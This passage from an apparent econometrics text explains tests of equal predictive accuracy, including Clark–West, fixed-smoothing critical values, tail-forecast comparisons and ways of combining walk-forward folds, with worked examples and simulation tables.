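Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, offer a much simpler test that corrects the negative shift directly. Estimating one useless parameter from $R$ observations adds roughly $\sigma^2/R$ to the expected squared error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unpredictable part of the outcome. So $k$ useless parameters raise the larger model's expected loss by about $\sigma^2 k/R$.

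The analyst doesn't need to calculate this cost from the formula. If the extra parameters are useless, the two forecasts differ only because of estimation error, so the mean squared gap between them measures the cost. Clark and West add the squared gap to each loss difference:

$$\text{adjusted difference} = e_1^2 - e_2^2 + (f_1 - f_2)^2 .$$

The test statistic is the mean adjusted difference divided by its standard error. The analyst rejects the hypothesis that the two models are equally accurate at their true parameters if the statistic is above 1.282 for a 10% test, or 1.645 for a 5% test.

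Using the actual gap is safer than the formula. In one of Clark and West's simulations, $\sigma^2$ was 18, $R$ was 120 and there was one useless parameter, so the formula gives 0.15. The actual average squared gap was 0.25, probably because the predictor was very persistent and often drifted far from its average in the training window.

Suppose the mean raw difference is −0.005, so the larger model forecast slightly worse, and the mean squared gap between the forecasts is 0.025. The adjusted difference is $-0.005 + 0.025 = 0.020$. If its standard error is 0.010, the statistic is 2.0, and a 5% test rejects in favour of the larger model.

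The adjustment turns the loss difference into a familiar quantity. The gap between the forecasts equals the gap between their errors, apart from the sign, so

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 + (e_1 - e_2)^2 = 2e_1^2 - 2e_1e_2 = 2e_1(e_1 - e_2) .$$

This is twice the encompassing term. The factor of 2 cancels when the analyst divides by the standard error, so the Clark–West statistic is the same as ENC-t.

The earlier table of critical values helps explain why normal critical values work reasonably well. In the full set of simulated values, the correct 10% values for ENC-t are nearly always below 1.282, and the correct 5% values are always above it. In large samples, a nominal 10% test using 1.282 therefore has a true size of roughly 5% to 10%. Across Clark and West's 48 sets of one-step simulations, the median size was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the unadjusted DM test.

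The theory behind this result covers one-step forecasts whose error variance doesn't depend on the predictors, and other forecasts if there is exactly one extra parameter. In both cases it requires large samples. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a description of an open-source forecasting app, correctly gives the null hypothesis of the Clark–West test as equal population accuracy. But the app uses normal critical values at every horizon, and the 25.9% rejection rate for ENC-t at a horizon of twelve suggests that the app's long-horizon results are unreliable in short samples.

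### How the larger model can win with worse forecasts

In the worked example, the test favoured the model with the higher mean squared error. This result makes sense only if the null hypothesis is equal accuracy at the true parameter values.

The zero forecast and the estimated mean can reproduce the example's numbers. Let the true mean be 0.1, the noise variance 1 and the training window 67 observations. At the true parameter values, the larger model's expected squared error is lower by $0.1^2 = 0.010$. Estimating the mean costs $1/67$, or about 0.015. The raw difference is the advantage minus the cost, and the squared gap is the advantage plus the cost:

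$$0.010 - 0.015 = -0.005, \qquad 0.010 + 0.015 = 0.025 .$$

Adding the two cancels the effect of estimation error and leaves 0.020, twice the advantage at the true parameters. The test correctly rejects a mean of zero, but with 67 observations the zero forecast is still more accurate.

The forecaster can still use the finding by combining the forecasts. The best weight on the larger model is the mean encompassing term divided by the mean squared gap, which is $0.010/0.025 = 0.4$. The mean squared error of this combination is 0.004 below the smaller model's, whereas that of the larger model alone is 0.005 above the smaller model's.

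Clark and West found the same pattern in real data. They forecast US output growth for 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004, with and without an index of economic activity. With rolling windows, the mean squared error was 3.89 for the smaller model and 3.93 for the larger one. The adjustment was a little over 1, and the statistic was 2.07, which clearly rejects the null at the 5% level. By the arithmetic above, a combination with about half the weight on each model would have lowered the mean squared error by roughly 6%, although nobody could have known the best weight in advance.

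Their stock-return example was weaker. Adding the dividend–price ratio to a constant raised the mean squared error from 18.91 to 19.14 with expanding windows. The adjusted statistic was 1.17, which is below the standard normal 10% critical value of 1.282 but above the correct 10% critical value.

Some researchers report a significant Clark–West result only if the larger model also had the lower mean squared error. *Ultimate Forward Rate Prediction and its Application to Bond Yield Forecasting* (2026) follows this rule. The rule excludes significant results where the larger model forecast worse, but it doesn't make the test one of whether the two methods are equally accurate. Suppose that, with a given rolling window, the larger model's advantage exactly offsets the error added by estimating its extra parameters, so the methods are equally accurate. In a long evaluation sample, the Clark–West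 test will almost always reject, and the larger model will have the lower mean squared error about half the time. Researchers following the rule would then report a significant improvement in about half of all samples.

### Newer ways round the zero variance

Other recent tests restore a positive variance so that normal critical values apply. In *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020), Pitarakis averages the two models' squared errors over different but overlapping stretches of the evaluation sample. For example, he might use all 100 errors from one model and the first 90 from the other. If the models are equally accurate at the true parameters, both averages estimate the same number but are no longer identical.

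Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, develops a version that uses all the data and works at longer horizons. Under the encompassing null, $e_1^2$ and $e_1e_2$ have the same mean. He estimates the mean of $e_1^2$ with an ordinary average. For $e_1e_2$, he splits the sample into two unequal parts, averages each part, and takes the midpoint of the two averages. With 100 outcomes split after the 40th, each early outcome gets a weight of 1/80 and each later one 1/120. An equal split would reproduce the ordinary average, and the variance would again be zero.

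Pitarakis shows that the test allows for persistent predictors and temporary changes in volatility. A lasting change in volatility is more of a problem because it can cause a false rejection. Suppose the models are identical and their error variance is 1 for the first 40 outcomes and 2 for the last 60. The ordinary average is about 1.6 and the split average about 1.5. With normal errors, the gap of 0.1 is about twice its standard error, which is enough to reject in favour of a useless predictor. An analyst should therefore plot the squared errors before using either of Pitarakis's tests. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, a 2025 paper, extends both tests to larger models whose extra predictors are themselves estimates, such as factors that summarise many economic series.

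A similar problem arises with models that overlap but aren't nested. Suppose model 1 forecasts inflation from past inflation and oil prices, and model 2 from past inflation and unemployment. If oil prices and unemployment are both useless, the models are identical at their true parameters and the variance is zero. If both predictors help equally, the variance is positive and the DM test works, but the analyst doesn't know which case applies.

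Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, solve this by adding a little artificial noise to the DM statistic:

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar d + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\sum \varepsilon_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega_d^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{T}\sum \varepsilon_t^2}} .$$

The $\varepsilon_t$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. If $\eta^2 = 0.01$ and the estimated long-run variance is 4, the noise makes up about 0.25% of the total variance and hardly matters. If the long-run variance is instead 0.0001, the noise makes up 99% of the total, and the statistic is approximately normal because the noise is normal. The paper gives a formula for choosing $\eta$ from the data.

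In their simulations, the test rejected true null hypotheses at close to the chosen rate whether or not the models overlapped. The ordinary DM test rejected too rarely with overlapping models and too often with non-nested ones. The disadvantage of using random draws is that two analysts with the same data can get different p-values, so analysts should fix the random seed in advance.

### Which test for which claim

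To test a claim about the true parameters, the analyst should also consider an F-test on the full sample, as Diebold recommends. In one of Clark and McCracken's simulations of a weak predictor, with 100 training and 40 evaluation observations, the F-test had power of 38%, against 33% for ENC-F, 27% for ENC-t and 23% for MSE-t. But when an automatic criterion (AIC) chose the number of lags, the F-test's size rose to 13.3% at the 10% level, while the out-of-sample tests stayed between 10.2% and 12.0%.

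A forecaster choosing a method for next month should compare the raw losses, which include the effect of estimation error. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) gives an example with many series, only some of which need an intercept. A method that estimates an intercept for every series is more accurate for the series that need one and less accurate for the rest. The Clark–West adjustment would remove the estimation error that makes the method less accurate for those remaining series.

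| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The extra predictors help at the true parameter values, one step ahead | Clark–West with normal critical values, or ENC-F with bootstrap critical values for more power |
| The extra predictors help at the true parameter values, several steps ahead | ENC-F or ENC-t with bootstrap critical values |
| The larger method forecasts better with a training window of this length | DM test on the raw loss differences, with a rolling window and a standard error that allows for overlap between windows |
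| Two models with partly different predictors are equally accurate at the true parameter values | The random-noise test of Corradi and colleagues |

If the Clark–West test rejects but the smaller model has the lower unadjusted mean squared error, the forecaster should keep the smaller model or combine the two models' forecasts, and try the larger model again with a longer training window.

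## False rejections when the evaluation sample is short or strongly dependent

Errors in the estimated standard error make a DM test reject too often, even if the estimate is right on average. Suppose two forecasts are equally accurate and their mean loss difference has a true standard error of 0.10, which an analyst estimates as 0.06 half the time and 0.14 the other half. With an estimate of 0.06, a 5% test rejects whenever the mean loss difference is more than 0.118 from zero, which happens about 24% of the time. With an estimate of 0.14, it rejects less than 1% of the time. The test's size is therefore about 12%, because the low estimates add far more false rejections than the high ones remove.

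Estimates of the long-run variance also tend to be too low, both because of the bias that the small-sample correction addresses and because the analyst may leave out lags at which the loss differences are still correlated. If the estimate were half the true variance, a 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 17% of the time, even with no sampling noise in the estimate.

### Negative variance estimates

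Extending the standard formula from $h-1$ lags to all $T-1$ would make the variance estimate exactly zero, because deviations from the sample mean sum to zero. Short samples with long horizons come close to this. With eight uncorrelated loss differences and $h = 6$, the expected estimate is only 9% of the true variance, and the estimate can easily be negative by chance.

In their 2017 study, Harvey and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 10,000 simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts for each setting. These are the shares of samples with a negative estimate when the forecast errors were uncorrelated over time:

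| Outcomes | $h = 2$ | $h = 4$ | $h = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.4% | 27.5% | 42.2% |
| 16 | 1.5% | 12.0% | 21.7% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Negative estimates were less common when the errors were strongly correlated, but at $h = 6$ they still occurred in 12.1% of samples of 16 and 36.7% of samples of eight. A simulation modelled on a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead, gave a negative estimate about a third of the time.

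Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero. The statistic is then infinite, and a two-sided test always rejects. Harvey and colleagues compared this rule with several others in two-sided tests at the 10% level. The table shows their results for 16 outcomes and $h = 6$. To compare power fairly, they first adjusted each test's critical value to give it a size of exactly 10%. They then measured power with one forecast's error variance set to seven times the other's.

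| Response to a negative estimate | Size, uncorrelated errors | Size, strongly correlated errors | Power, uncorrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 34.0% | 27.7% | – |
| Do not reject | 12.3% | 15.6% | 44.1% |
| Use the ordinary variance instead | 14.5% | 20.8% | 54.5% |
| Give longer lags less weight | 19.6% | 21.8% | 50.6% |
| Use a fixed-$m$ test for every sample | 9.2% | 11.8% | 63.2% |

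With eight outcomes, the nominal 10% test under the first rule rejected a true null hypothesis 46.9% of the time. A negative variance estimate, or an enormous statistic computed after replacing one, provides no information about the forecasts. The simplest defensible response is not to reject the null, but the fixed-$m$ test in the last row has better size and power.

### Critical values that allow for a noisy variance

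The small-sample correction uses a t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom, as if a long-run variance could be estimated as precisely as the variance of independent observations. The estimate is much noisier when it includes many autocovariances, so the critical value is still too small.

Fixed-smoothing critical values address this problem. The usual theory assumes that the analyst uses an ever smaller fraction of the available lags as the sample grows, so that the variance estimate converges to the true variance. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) instead held that fraction constant. The estimate then stays random however large the sample is, and the critical values come from the distribution of a normal variable divided by a random standard error. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, showed that this approach also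 works for comparing forecasting methods with bounded training windows.

The fixed-$b$ version has four steps:

1. Choose a bandwidth $M$, which sets how many lags count. Coroneo and Iacone use $\sqrt{T}$, rounded down. The software by Shin and Schor uses $1.3\sqrt{T}$, rounded up.
2. Estimate the long-run variance with Newey–West weights, which fall steadily to zero at lag $M$ and rule out a negative estimate:

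$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\left(1 - \frac{j}{M}\right)\hat\gamma_j .$$

3. Compute the DM statistic with this estimate.
4. Let $b = M/T$, and reject equal accuracy in a two-sided 5% test if the statistic is further from zero than

$$1.9600 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3 .$$

If $b$ is close to zero, the critical value is the familiar 1.96. It is 2.08 for $T = 128$ and $M = 5$.

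For the twelve loss differences used earlier to compute the DM statistic, the first rule gives $M = 3$ and $b = 0.25$. The variance is 0.249 and the first two autocovariances are −0.021 and −0.198, which get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The long-run variance is $0.249 - 0.028 - 0.132 = 0.089$, the statistic is 4.05 and the critical value is 2.72.

The fixed-$m$ version estimates the long-run variance from slow waves in the loss differences. For each $j$ from 1 to $m$, the analyst measures how closely the series follows a wave that completes $j$ cycles over the evaluation sample:

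$$A_j = \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t \cos\frac{2\pi j t}{T}, \qquad B_j = \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t \sin\frac{2\pi j t}{T}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{A_j^2 + B_j^2}{T} .$$

The estimate is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Each wave contributes a cosine term and a sine term, which are roughly independent, so with $m$ waves the critical value comes from a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set $m$ to the cube root of $T$, rounded down.

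With twelve observations, $m = 2$. The two values of $A_j^2 + B_j^2$ are 0.854 and 0.310, so the long-run variance is $(0.854 + 0.310)/24 = 0.0485$. The statistic is 5.5, and the critical value with four degrees of freedom is 2.78.

Both statistics are much larger than the 2.32 from the standard corrected test, so these methods are not simply stricter. The fixed-$m$ estimate uses only waves that complete one or two cycles over the sample, so it leaves out the possible seasonal pattern, which has three cycles. The fixed-$b$ estimate includes the negative autocovariance at lag 2.

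A larger $M$ or a smaller $m$ controls size better but reduces power. In one simulation with 50 uncorrelated loss differences, Coroneo and Iacone found power of 88% with $m = 13$, 73% with $m = 3$ and 36% with $m = 1$.

### The survey example with seven versions of the test

The earlier comparison of professional forecasts of current-quarter US output growth with a no-change forecast covered 40 quarters, from 2007 to 2016. Shin and Schor applied seven versions of the test to the same loss differences. The critical values below follow from the rules they give for each version:

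| Version | Statistic | 5% critical value | Equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM, no autocovariances | 2.79 | 1.96 | Rejected |
| With small-sample correction | 2.76 | 2.02 ($t$, 39 degrees of freedom) | Rejected |
| Newey–West, $M = 4$ | 2.24 | 1.96 | Rejected |
| Fixed-$b$, $M = 9$ | 2.26 | 2.64 ($b = 0.225$) | Not rejected |
| Cosine waves, $B = 4$ | 1.83 | 2.78 ($t$, 4 degrees of freedom) | Not rejected |
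| Fixed-$m$, $m = 3$ | 1.98 | 2.45 ($t$, 6 degrees of freedom) | Not rejected |
| Means of five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 ($t$, 4 degrees of freedom) | Not rejected |

The cosine version resembles fixed-$m$ but uses $B$ cosine waves that complete half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. The last version is an ordinary t-test on the means of consecutive blocks.

The Newey–West and fixed-$b$ statistics are almost identical, and one test rejects while the other does not only because their critical values differ. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the four robust versions when they disagree with the other group. They also recomputed the fixed-$b$ test for a range of bandwidths, and it rejected only for $M = 1$, 2 and 3, which leave out most of the correlation.

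The robust tests still give some evidence in favour of the survey, since the fixed-$b$, fixed-$m$ and block versions all reject equal accuracy at the 10% level. But the p-value rises from about 0.005 with the original test to about 0.095 with fixed-$m$, so an analyst should describe the survey's advantage as suggestive and not treat the forecasts as equally good.

### Size and power in simulations

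Shin and Schor also tested these methods in simulations where the right answer was known. They used McCracken's comparison of a zero forecast with a rolling mean, and set the true mean so that the two methods tied. The table shows the size of 5% tests with 75 outcomes, averaged over training windows of 25 to 175 observations:

| Version | $h = 1$ | $h = 3$ | $h = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
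| With small-sample correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Newey–West, $M = 4$, normal critical values | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Newey–West, $M = 12$, normal critical values | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Fixed-$b$, $M = 12$ | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Cosine waves | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% |

Adding more lags without changing the critical values made the test worse at the two shorter horizons. The rows with $M = 12$ use the same statistic, and switching to the fixed-$b$ critical value of 2.44 removes nearly all the excess rejections.

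In this design, the rolling window makes the loss differences correlated well beyond lag $h-1$. A second design limited the correlation to $h-1$ lags, as the original test assumes. At $h = 12$, the sizes were still 15.5% for the original test, 10.3% with the correction and 4.8% for fixed-$b$. Most of the excess therefore comes from estimating eleven autocovariances with only 75 outcomes, not from ignoring correlation at longer lags. With 1,000 outcomes in the first design, the sizes of all six versions were between 2.4% and 5.5%.

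To measure power, Shin and Schor shortened the training window to 25 observations, which made the estimated mean the less accurate forecast. They took critical values from the simulations with equally accurate methods to remove the effect of differences in size. With 75 outcomes, every version of the test had very little power. At $h = 1$, power was 8.6% for the original and corrected tests, 12.7% for fixed-$b$ and 12.1% for cosine waves. At $h = 12$, all versions had power between 6.2% and 7.6%. With 1,000 outcomes and $h = 1$, power was 75.1% for the original test and 80.6% for fixed-$b$.

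These results seem to conflict with those of Harvey and colleagues, who found that the corrected test had more power than the fixed-$m$ test at $h = 1$. With 16 outcomes, the corrected test had 82.0% power and the fixed-$m$ test had 65.5%. With 64 outcomes and a smaller true difference, the figures were 69.9% and 64.2%.

The two studies simulated different data. In the 2017 design, one-step forecast errors were independent over time, so the ordinary variance was the correct one. With 16 outcomes, the corrected test estimated it with 15 degrees of freedom, while fixed-$m$ used only four, discarding information. In the design by Shin and Schor, overlapping training windows made even one-step loss differences correlated, and the true differences in accuracy were far smaller than in the 2017 design. The power gap they found at $h = 1$ is weak evidence that fixed-$b$ is more powerful, because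 it is only about four percentage points and their critical values came from simulations with longer training windows than those used to measure power.

The corrected test is the better choice for one-step forecasts whose loss differences show no autocorrelation. A fixed-smoothing test is better for longer horizons or visibly correlated loss differences.

### How many survey results survive

Coroneo and Iacone used both kinds of test to compare the US survey with a no-change forecast for output growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate. They looked at five horizons, from the current quarter to four quarters ahead, over 30 years and in each decade separately. Counting the two-sided rejections at the 5% level in their results gives:

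| Evaluation sample | Comparisons | Standard test | Fixed-$b$ | Fixed-$m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decades, 40 quarters each | 60 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 1987–2016, 120 quarters | 20 | 16 | 13 | 9 |

When each decade was tested separately, more than half of the standard test's rejections disappeared under the fixed-$b$ test. The clearest case is the forecast of current-quarter unemployment from 2007 to 2016. The standard statistic was 2.83, but it used no autocovariances because the forecast was for the current quarter. The loss differences had a first autocorrelation of 0.665, mainly because the no-change forecast repeatedly erred in the same direction. The fixed-$b$ estimate of the long-run variance was about 2.4 times the ordinary variance, which reduced the statistic to 1.81, not significant even at the 10% level.

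The European Central Bank's survey gave a similar result over 44 quarters. For output growth one year ahead, the standard statistic was 2.09. The fixed-$b$ statistic was 1.84 and the fixed-$m$ statistic was 1.54, and neither was significant at the 10% level.

The paper concludes that the surveys' apparent advantage was partly spurious. Its simulations support this conclusion. With 120 outcomes and strongly correlated errors, a standard 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis 13% of the time, while the fixed-smoothing tests stayed close to 5%. But some of the rejections that disappeared under the fixed-smoothing tests may have been correct, because these tests also have somewhat less power and will miss some real advantages with only 40 quarters of data.

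### Loss differences that wander

Fixed-smoothing critical values work only if the sample is long enough for the loss differences to return to their mean many times. If their autocorrelation is 0.9 at lag 1 and declines geometrically, 50 observations estimate the mean about as precisely as three independent ones. The series may spend most of the sample above or below its true mean, in which case the sample average is far from the true mean and the deviations from that average do little to reveal the error.

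In their paper on strong dependence, Coroneo and Iacone simulated one forecast that followed a predictor but got the outcome's average level wrong, and another that got the level right but ignored the predictor. The more persistent the predictor, the more persistent the loss differences. The table shows how often a 5% fixed-$b$ test with 50 outcomes and $M = 7$ rejected equal accuracy:

| Predictor's autocorrelation | Forecasts equally accurate | Expected losses differ by 1 |
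|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 48.2% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.9 | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| 0.95 | 38.0% | 34.3% |
| 0.99 | 71.0% | 70.6% |

At 0.9, the test rejected more often when the forecasts were equally accurate than when they were not. At 0.99, it rejected about 70% of the time in both cases, so a rejection was not evidence of unequal accuracy. Power initially falls partly because a more persistent predictor also makes the loss differences more variable. Doubling the sample to 100 outcomes, with $M = 10$, reduced the false rejection rate at 0.9 only from 22.9% to 18.0%.

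The theory in the published version explains the last rows of the table. As the loss differences approach a unit root (a random walk, with no fixed mean), a DM statistic with a relatively small bandwidth grows without limit, even if the forecasts are equally accurate. With a fixed-$b$ or fixed-$m$ estimate it doesn't grow, but its distribution has much fatter tails than the distribution used to set the critical values. Its distribution is also the same whether or not the forecasts are equally accurate.

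Benchmarks with persistent errors can cause this problem, so a good forecast may be harder to distinguish from a bad benchmark than from a fairly good one. Coroneo and Iacone give an example with euro-area inflation over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. Two quarters ahead, the mean squared error was 0.35 for a simple autoregression and 1.02 for the benchmark, which was the average inflation rate of the previous ten years. The loss differences had a first autocorrelation of 0.83. With a bandwidth of $M = 2$, which ignores most of this dependence, a fixed-$b$ test gave a statistic of 2.84 and rejected equal accuracy at the 5% level. With $M = 6$, which leaves the test little power, the statistic was 1.92 and the test didn't reject even at the 10% level.

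One suggestion is to run a unit-root test on the loss differences first. In this example, the test did not reject a unit root. Such tests have low power in short samples, so this result is a warning but doesn't prove that the series has a unit root. Some newer sequential tests make no assumption about dependence, but they require bounded loss differences, which squared error doesn't guarantee. If a plot shows only two or three long swings, the analyst should report that the sample contains only a few independent episodes, and put little weight on the p-value.

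### Tail forecasts

Forecasts of rare losses cause a different problem, which can occur even if the loss differences are independent. Suppose two forecasters predict the level that a stock's daily return will fall below on 2.5% of days. Forecast 1 is always −2% and forecast 2 is always −3%, so forecast 1 is less conservative. The usual loss for a forecast $q$ and a return $y$ is

$$0.025\,(y - q) + \max(q - y,\, 0) .$$

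If the return stays above −2%, the loss difference is −0.025, a small gain for forecast 1. If the return falls below −3%, the loss difference is +0.975. If returns never fall between the two forecasts and drop below −3% on exactly 2.5% of days, the expected loss difference is zero, so the forecasts are equally accurate.

On average, 6.25 of 250 daily returns fall below both forecasts. If only two do, the mean loss difference is −0.017, its estimated standard error is 0.0056 and the DM statistic is −3.0. So few low returns reduce both the mean loss difference and its estimated standard error, so forecast 1, the less conservative one, looks significantly better. When days are independent, the test wrongly rejects in favour of forecast 1 in 5.0% of samples and in favour of forecast 2 in about 0.5%, although each figure should be 2.5%.

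*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) generalises this argument. The loss difference equals a value known in advance unless the outcome falls beyond at least one of the forecasts, so the effective sample size is the number of these exceedances. A calibrated forecast at the 97.5% level is exceeded about six times in 250 trading days, the usual length of a regulatory test.

In simulations with 250 outcomes, the DM test wrongly favoured the narrower of two equally accurate 99% prediction intervals 12.0% of the time with normal errors and 18.6% of the time with fat-tailed ones, compared with a nominal rate of 2.5%. The small-sample correction and the fixed-$m$ test changed such rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they allow for a noisy variance estimate but not for skewness. The loss differences are skewed because the narrower interval does slightly better on most days and much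 worse on a few.

A bootstrap-t test can allow for this skewness. The analyst resamples the days many times, or blocks of days if the loss differences are correlated. For each resample, they subtract the original mean from the new mean and divide by the new standard error. The upper and lower critical values come from the two ends of the distribution of these statistics, so they need not be the same distance from zero. In the simulations, this test wrongly favoured the narrower interval at most 3.6% of the time in all but one setting, where the rate was 6.4%.

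Coelho also compared six risk models' forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall on seven stock indices. In 250-day windows at the 97.5% level, 73% of the significant DM results favoured the less conservative model. Of these results, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on all the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more conservative model. This gap of 11.5 percentage points is uncertain (95% interval 1.7 to 19.7) because the windows overlap across indices and the same returns enter many comparisons. With the bootstrap-t test, only 51% of significant results favoured the less conservative model, and the contradiction rates were closer, at 12.9% and 9.5%.

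*Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) found related problems in simulations. With up to two years of daily data, tests of forecasts at the 1% and 2.5% levels had little power against models that underestimated risk. Some significant results favoured the worse model.

Without an assumption about extreme losses, no amount of data can show that the less conservative of two expected shortfall forecasts is better, because a loss too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to reverse the ranking. Coelho proves this for any test that controls its error for every return distribution with a finite mean. Such a test can still show that the less conservative forecast is worse, because a larger unseen loss would only strengthen that conclusion.

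In the interval simulations, the DM test falsely rejected in favour of the narrower interval at more than twice the nominal rate whenever the expected number of exceedances was below 25. With fat-tailed errors, this sometimes happened with as many as 63 expected exceedances. It takes about 1,000 trading days to expect 25 exceedances at the 97.5% level and 2,500 at the 99% level, or roughly four and ten years. Bauer warns that the market may change over periods that long.

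## Combining results across folds

A walk-forward evaluation with $K$ folds produces $K$ blocks of loss differences, each from models trained on different data. An analyst can join the blocks into one series and test it once, run a t-test on the $K$ fold means, count the folds in which each forecast had the lower average loss, or test every fold separately.

These methods can disagree even on a small example. Splitting the twelve loss differences used earlier into four folds of three gives fold means of 0.33, 0.63, 0.23 and 0.20, so forecast 2 has the lower average loss in every fold.

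| Method | Result | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Join the folds and run the corrected DM test | 2.32 | 0.040 |
| t-test on the four fold means | 3.55 | 0.038 |
| Count the folds won | 4 out of 4 | 0.125 |
| Separate t-test in each fold | 1.02, 2.43, 0.53, 0.76 | 0.42, 0.14, 0.65, 0.53 |

For the t-test on fold means, the four means average 0.35 and have a standard deviation of 0.197. The standard error is $0.197/\sqrt{4} = 0.099$, so the t-statistic is 3.55, which exceeds the critical value of 3.18 with three degrees of freedom.

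The separate tests have almost no power, because three outcomes leave two degrees of freedom and a critical value of 4.30. Running many of them also makes a false rejection more likely. If two forecasts are equally accurate and the folds are independent, at least one of four 5% tests will reject about 19% of the time.

### Joining the folds

Joining the test periods is the natural default when they follow one another without gaps, because together they form the full evaluation sample. Ranco (2026) did this in *Do econophysics-inspired inputs improve neural covariance forecasting?*, which compared forecasts of the next day's variances and covariances for 29 US stocks. Each of the 11 folds had 189 days for training, 42 for choosing settings and 21 for testing. Ranco joined the test periods into one series of 231 days and ran one DM test against each of six competitors.

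Under a matrix version of QLIKE, the neural network's average loss was 0.0052 lower than that of HAR-RV, a simple regression on past daily, weekly and monthly volatility. The one-sided p-value was 0.151 after Holm's correction for testing six competitors. The network's average loss was 0.0001 higher than that of an LSTM, another type of neural network, with a p-value of 0.528.

Holm's method doubles the second-largest p-value, so the uncorrected p-value against HAR-RV was about 0.075. That implies a test statistic of about 1.4 and a standard error of about 0.0036. If the true difference were 0.0052, a two-sided 5% test would need roughly 880 days to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard error from a single 21-day fold would be about 0.012, more than twice that difference.

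Joining the folds doesn't remove the dependence within them. If the analyst refits a model only once per fold, every forecast in that fold shares the same estimation error. In the earlier comparison between a forecast of zero and an estimated mean, suppose the true mean is 0.1 and the analyst uses 100 training observations, refitting only after every 250 outcomes. Two loss differences from the same fold then have a correlation of only about 0.0025. But each fold contains so many pairs that the variance of its mean loss difference is about 62% larger than it would be if the loss differences were independent.

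A claim about a forecasting method must account for variation across training samples. Forecasts in the same fold share the error that comes from their training sample, which adds variance. A Diebold-Mariano test with only a few lags would miss most of this extra variance, but a t-test on fold means captures it because the shared error shifts the whole fold mean.

### Counting the folds won

A sign test checks whether one forecast won more folds than chance would explain. Its null hypothesis is that each forecast has an even chance of winning each fold, independently of the other folds. With $K$ folds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^K$, which occurs when one forecast wins every fold.

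| Folds | Smallest two-sided p-value | Wins needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | Impossible |
| 5 | 0.0625 | Impossible |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 9 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 10 |

With five folds, a two-sided test can't reach the 5% level even if one model wins every fold. A one-sided test can, with a p-value of 0.031, but it is valid only if the analyst chose the direction beforehand.

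Ranco also counted fold wins for models of sudden price jumps. In a Hawkes model, each jump temporarily makes further jumps more likely, whereas in a Poisson model jumps arrive at a constant rate. A Hawkes model fitted to one series of jumps beat the Poisson model in 9 of 11 folds, and a version with several linked series beat it in 7. The sign-test p-values are 0.065 and 0.55, so neither count is significant at the 5% level.

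Counting wins also ignores their size. Suppose forecast 2's loss is 0.1 lower than forecast 1's in nine folds and 2 higher in the tenth. The sign test favours forecast 2 with a p-value of 0.021, but forecast 1 has the lower average loss. An analyst who cares about expected loss should use the count only as a description, alongside a test on the losses.

### When a t-test on fold means is valid

An ordinary t-test assumes that its observations are independent, normal and equally variable. Fold means rarely have equal variances, since some folds cover calm periods and others cover crises. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, showed that unequal variances do not raise the size of a two-sided test above its nominal level when that level is 5% or lower. This result requires the means to be approximately independent and normal, each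 with an expected value of zero under the null hypothesis.

The result rests on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely, which holds for two or more blocks. The theorem also covers many symmetric fat-tailed distributions, including Student's t. At the 10% level, the usual critical values are guaranteed only for up to 14 blocks.

For time series, Ibragimov and Müller divide the sample into consecutive blocks of about equal length. If the dependence dies out quickly relative to block length, the block means are nearly independent. The test tolerates a little correlation; with four equally variable blocks, its size exceeds 7.5% only if the correlation between neighbouring means is above 0.18.

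They also tested the method on regressions with 128 observations, whose predictors and errors were strongly correlated over time. With an autocorrelation of 0.9, a 5% test on block estimates had a size of 5.1% with four blocks, 6.1% with eight and 7.8% with sixteen. A standard test with an automatically chosen bandwidth rejected 28.9% of the time. The block test did so well partly because the variances differed between blocks, which made it reject less often and offset some of the effect of the correlation.

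Using few blocks reduces power because it raises the critical value, which is 12.71 with two blocks, 3.18 with four and 2.26 with ten. For independent observations, Ibragimov and Müller compared the block test with one that uses the true variance. The largest loss of power was 32 percentage points with four blocks, 13 with eight and 5.8 with sixteen.

Shin and Schor included the block test in their simulations of a zero forecast against a rolling mean, where the loss differences were correlated well beyond lag $h-1$ in the first design and only up to that lag in the second. The table shows the results for 5% tests, with power adjusted for differences in size:

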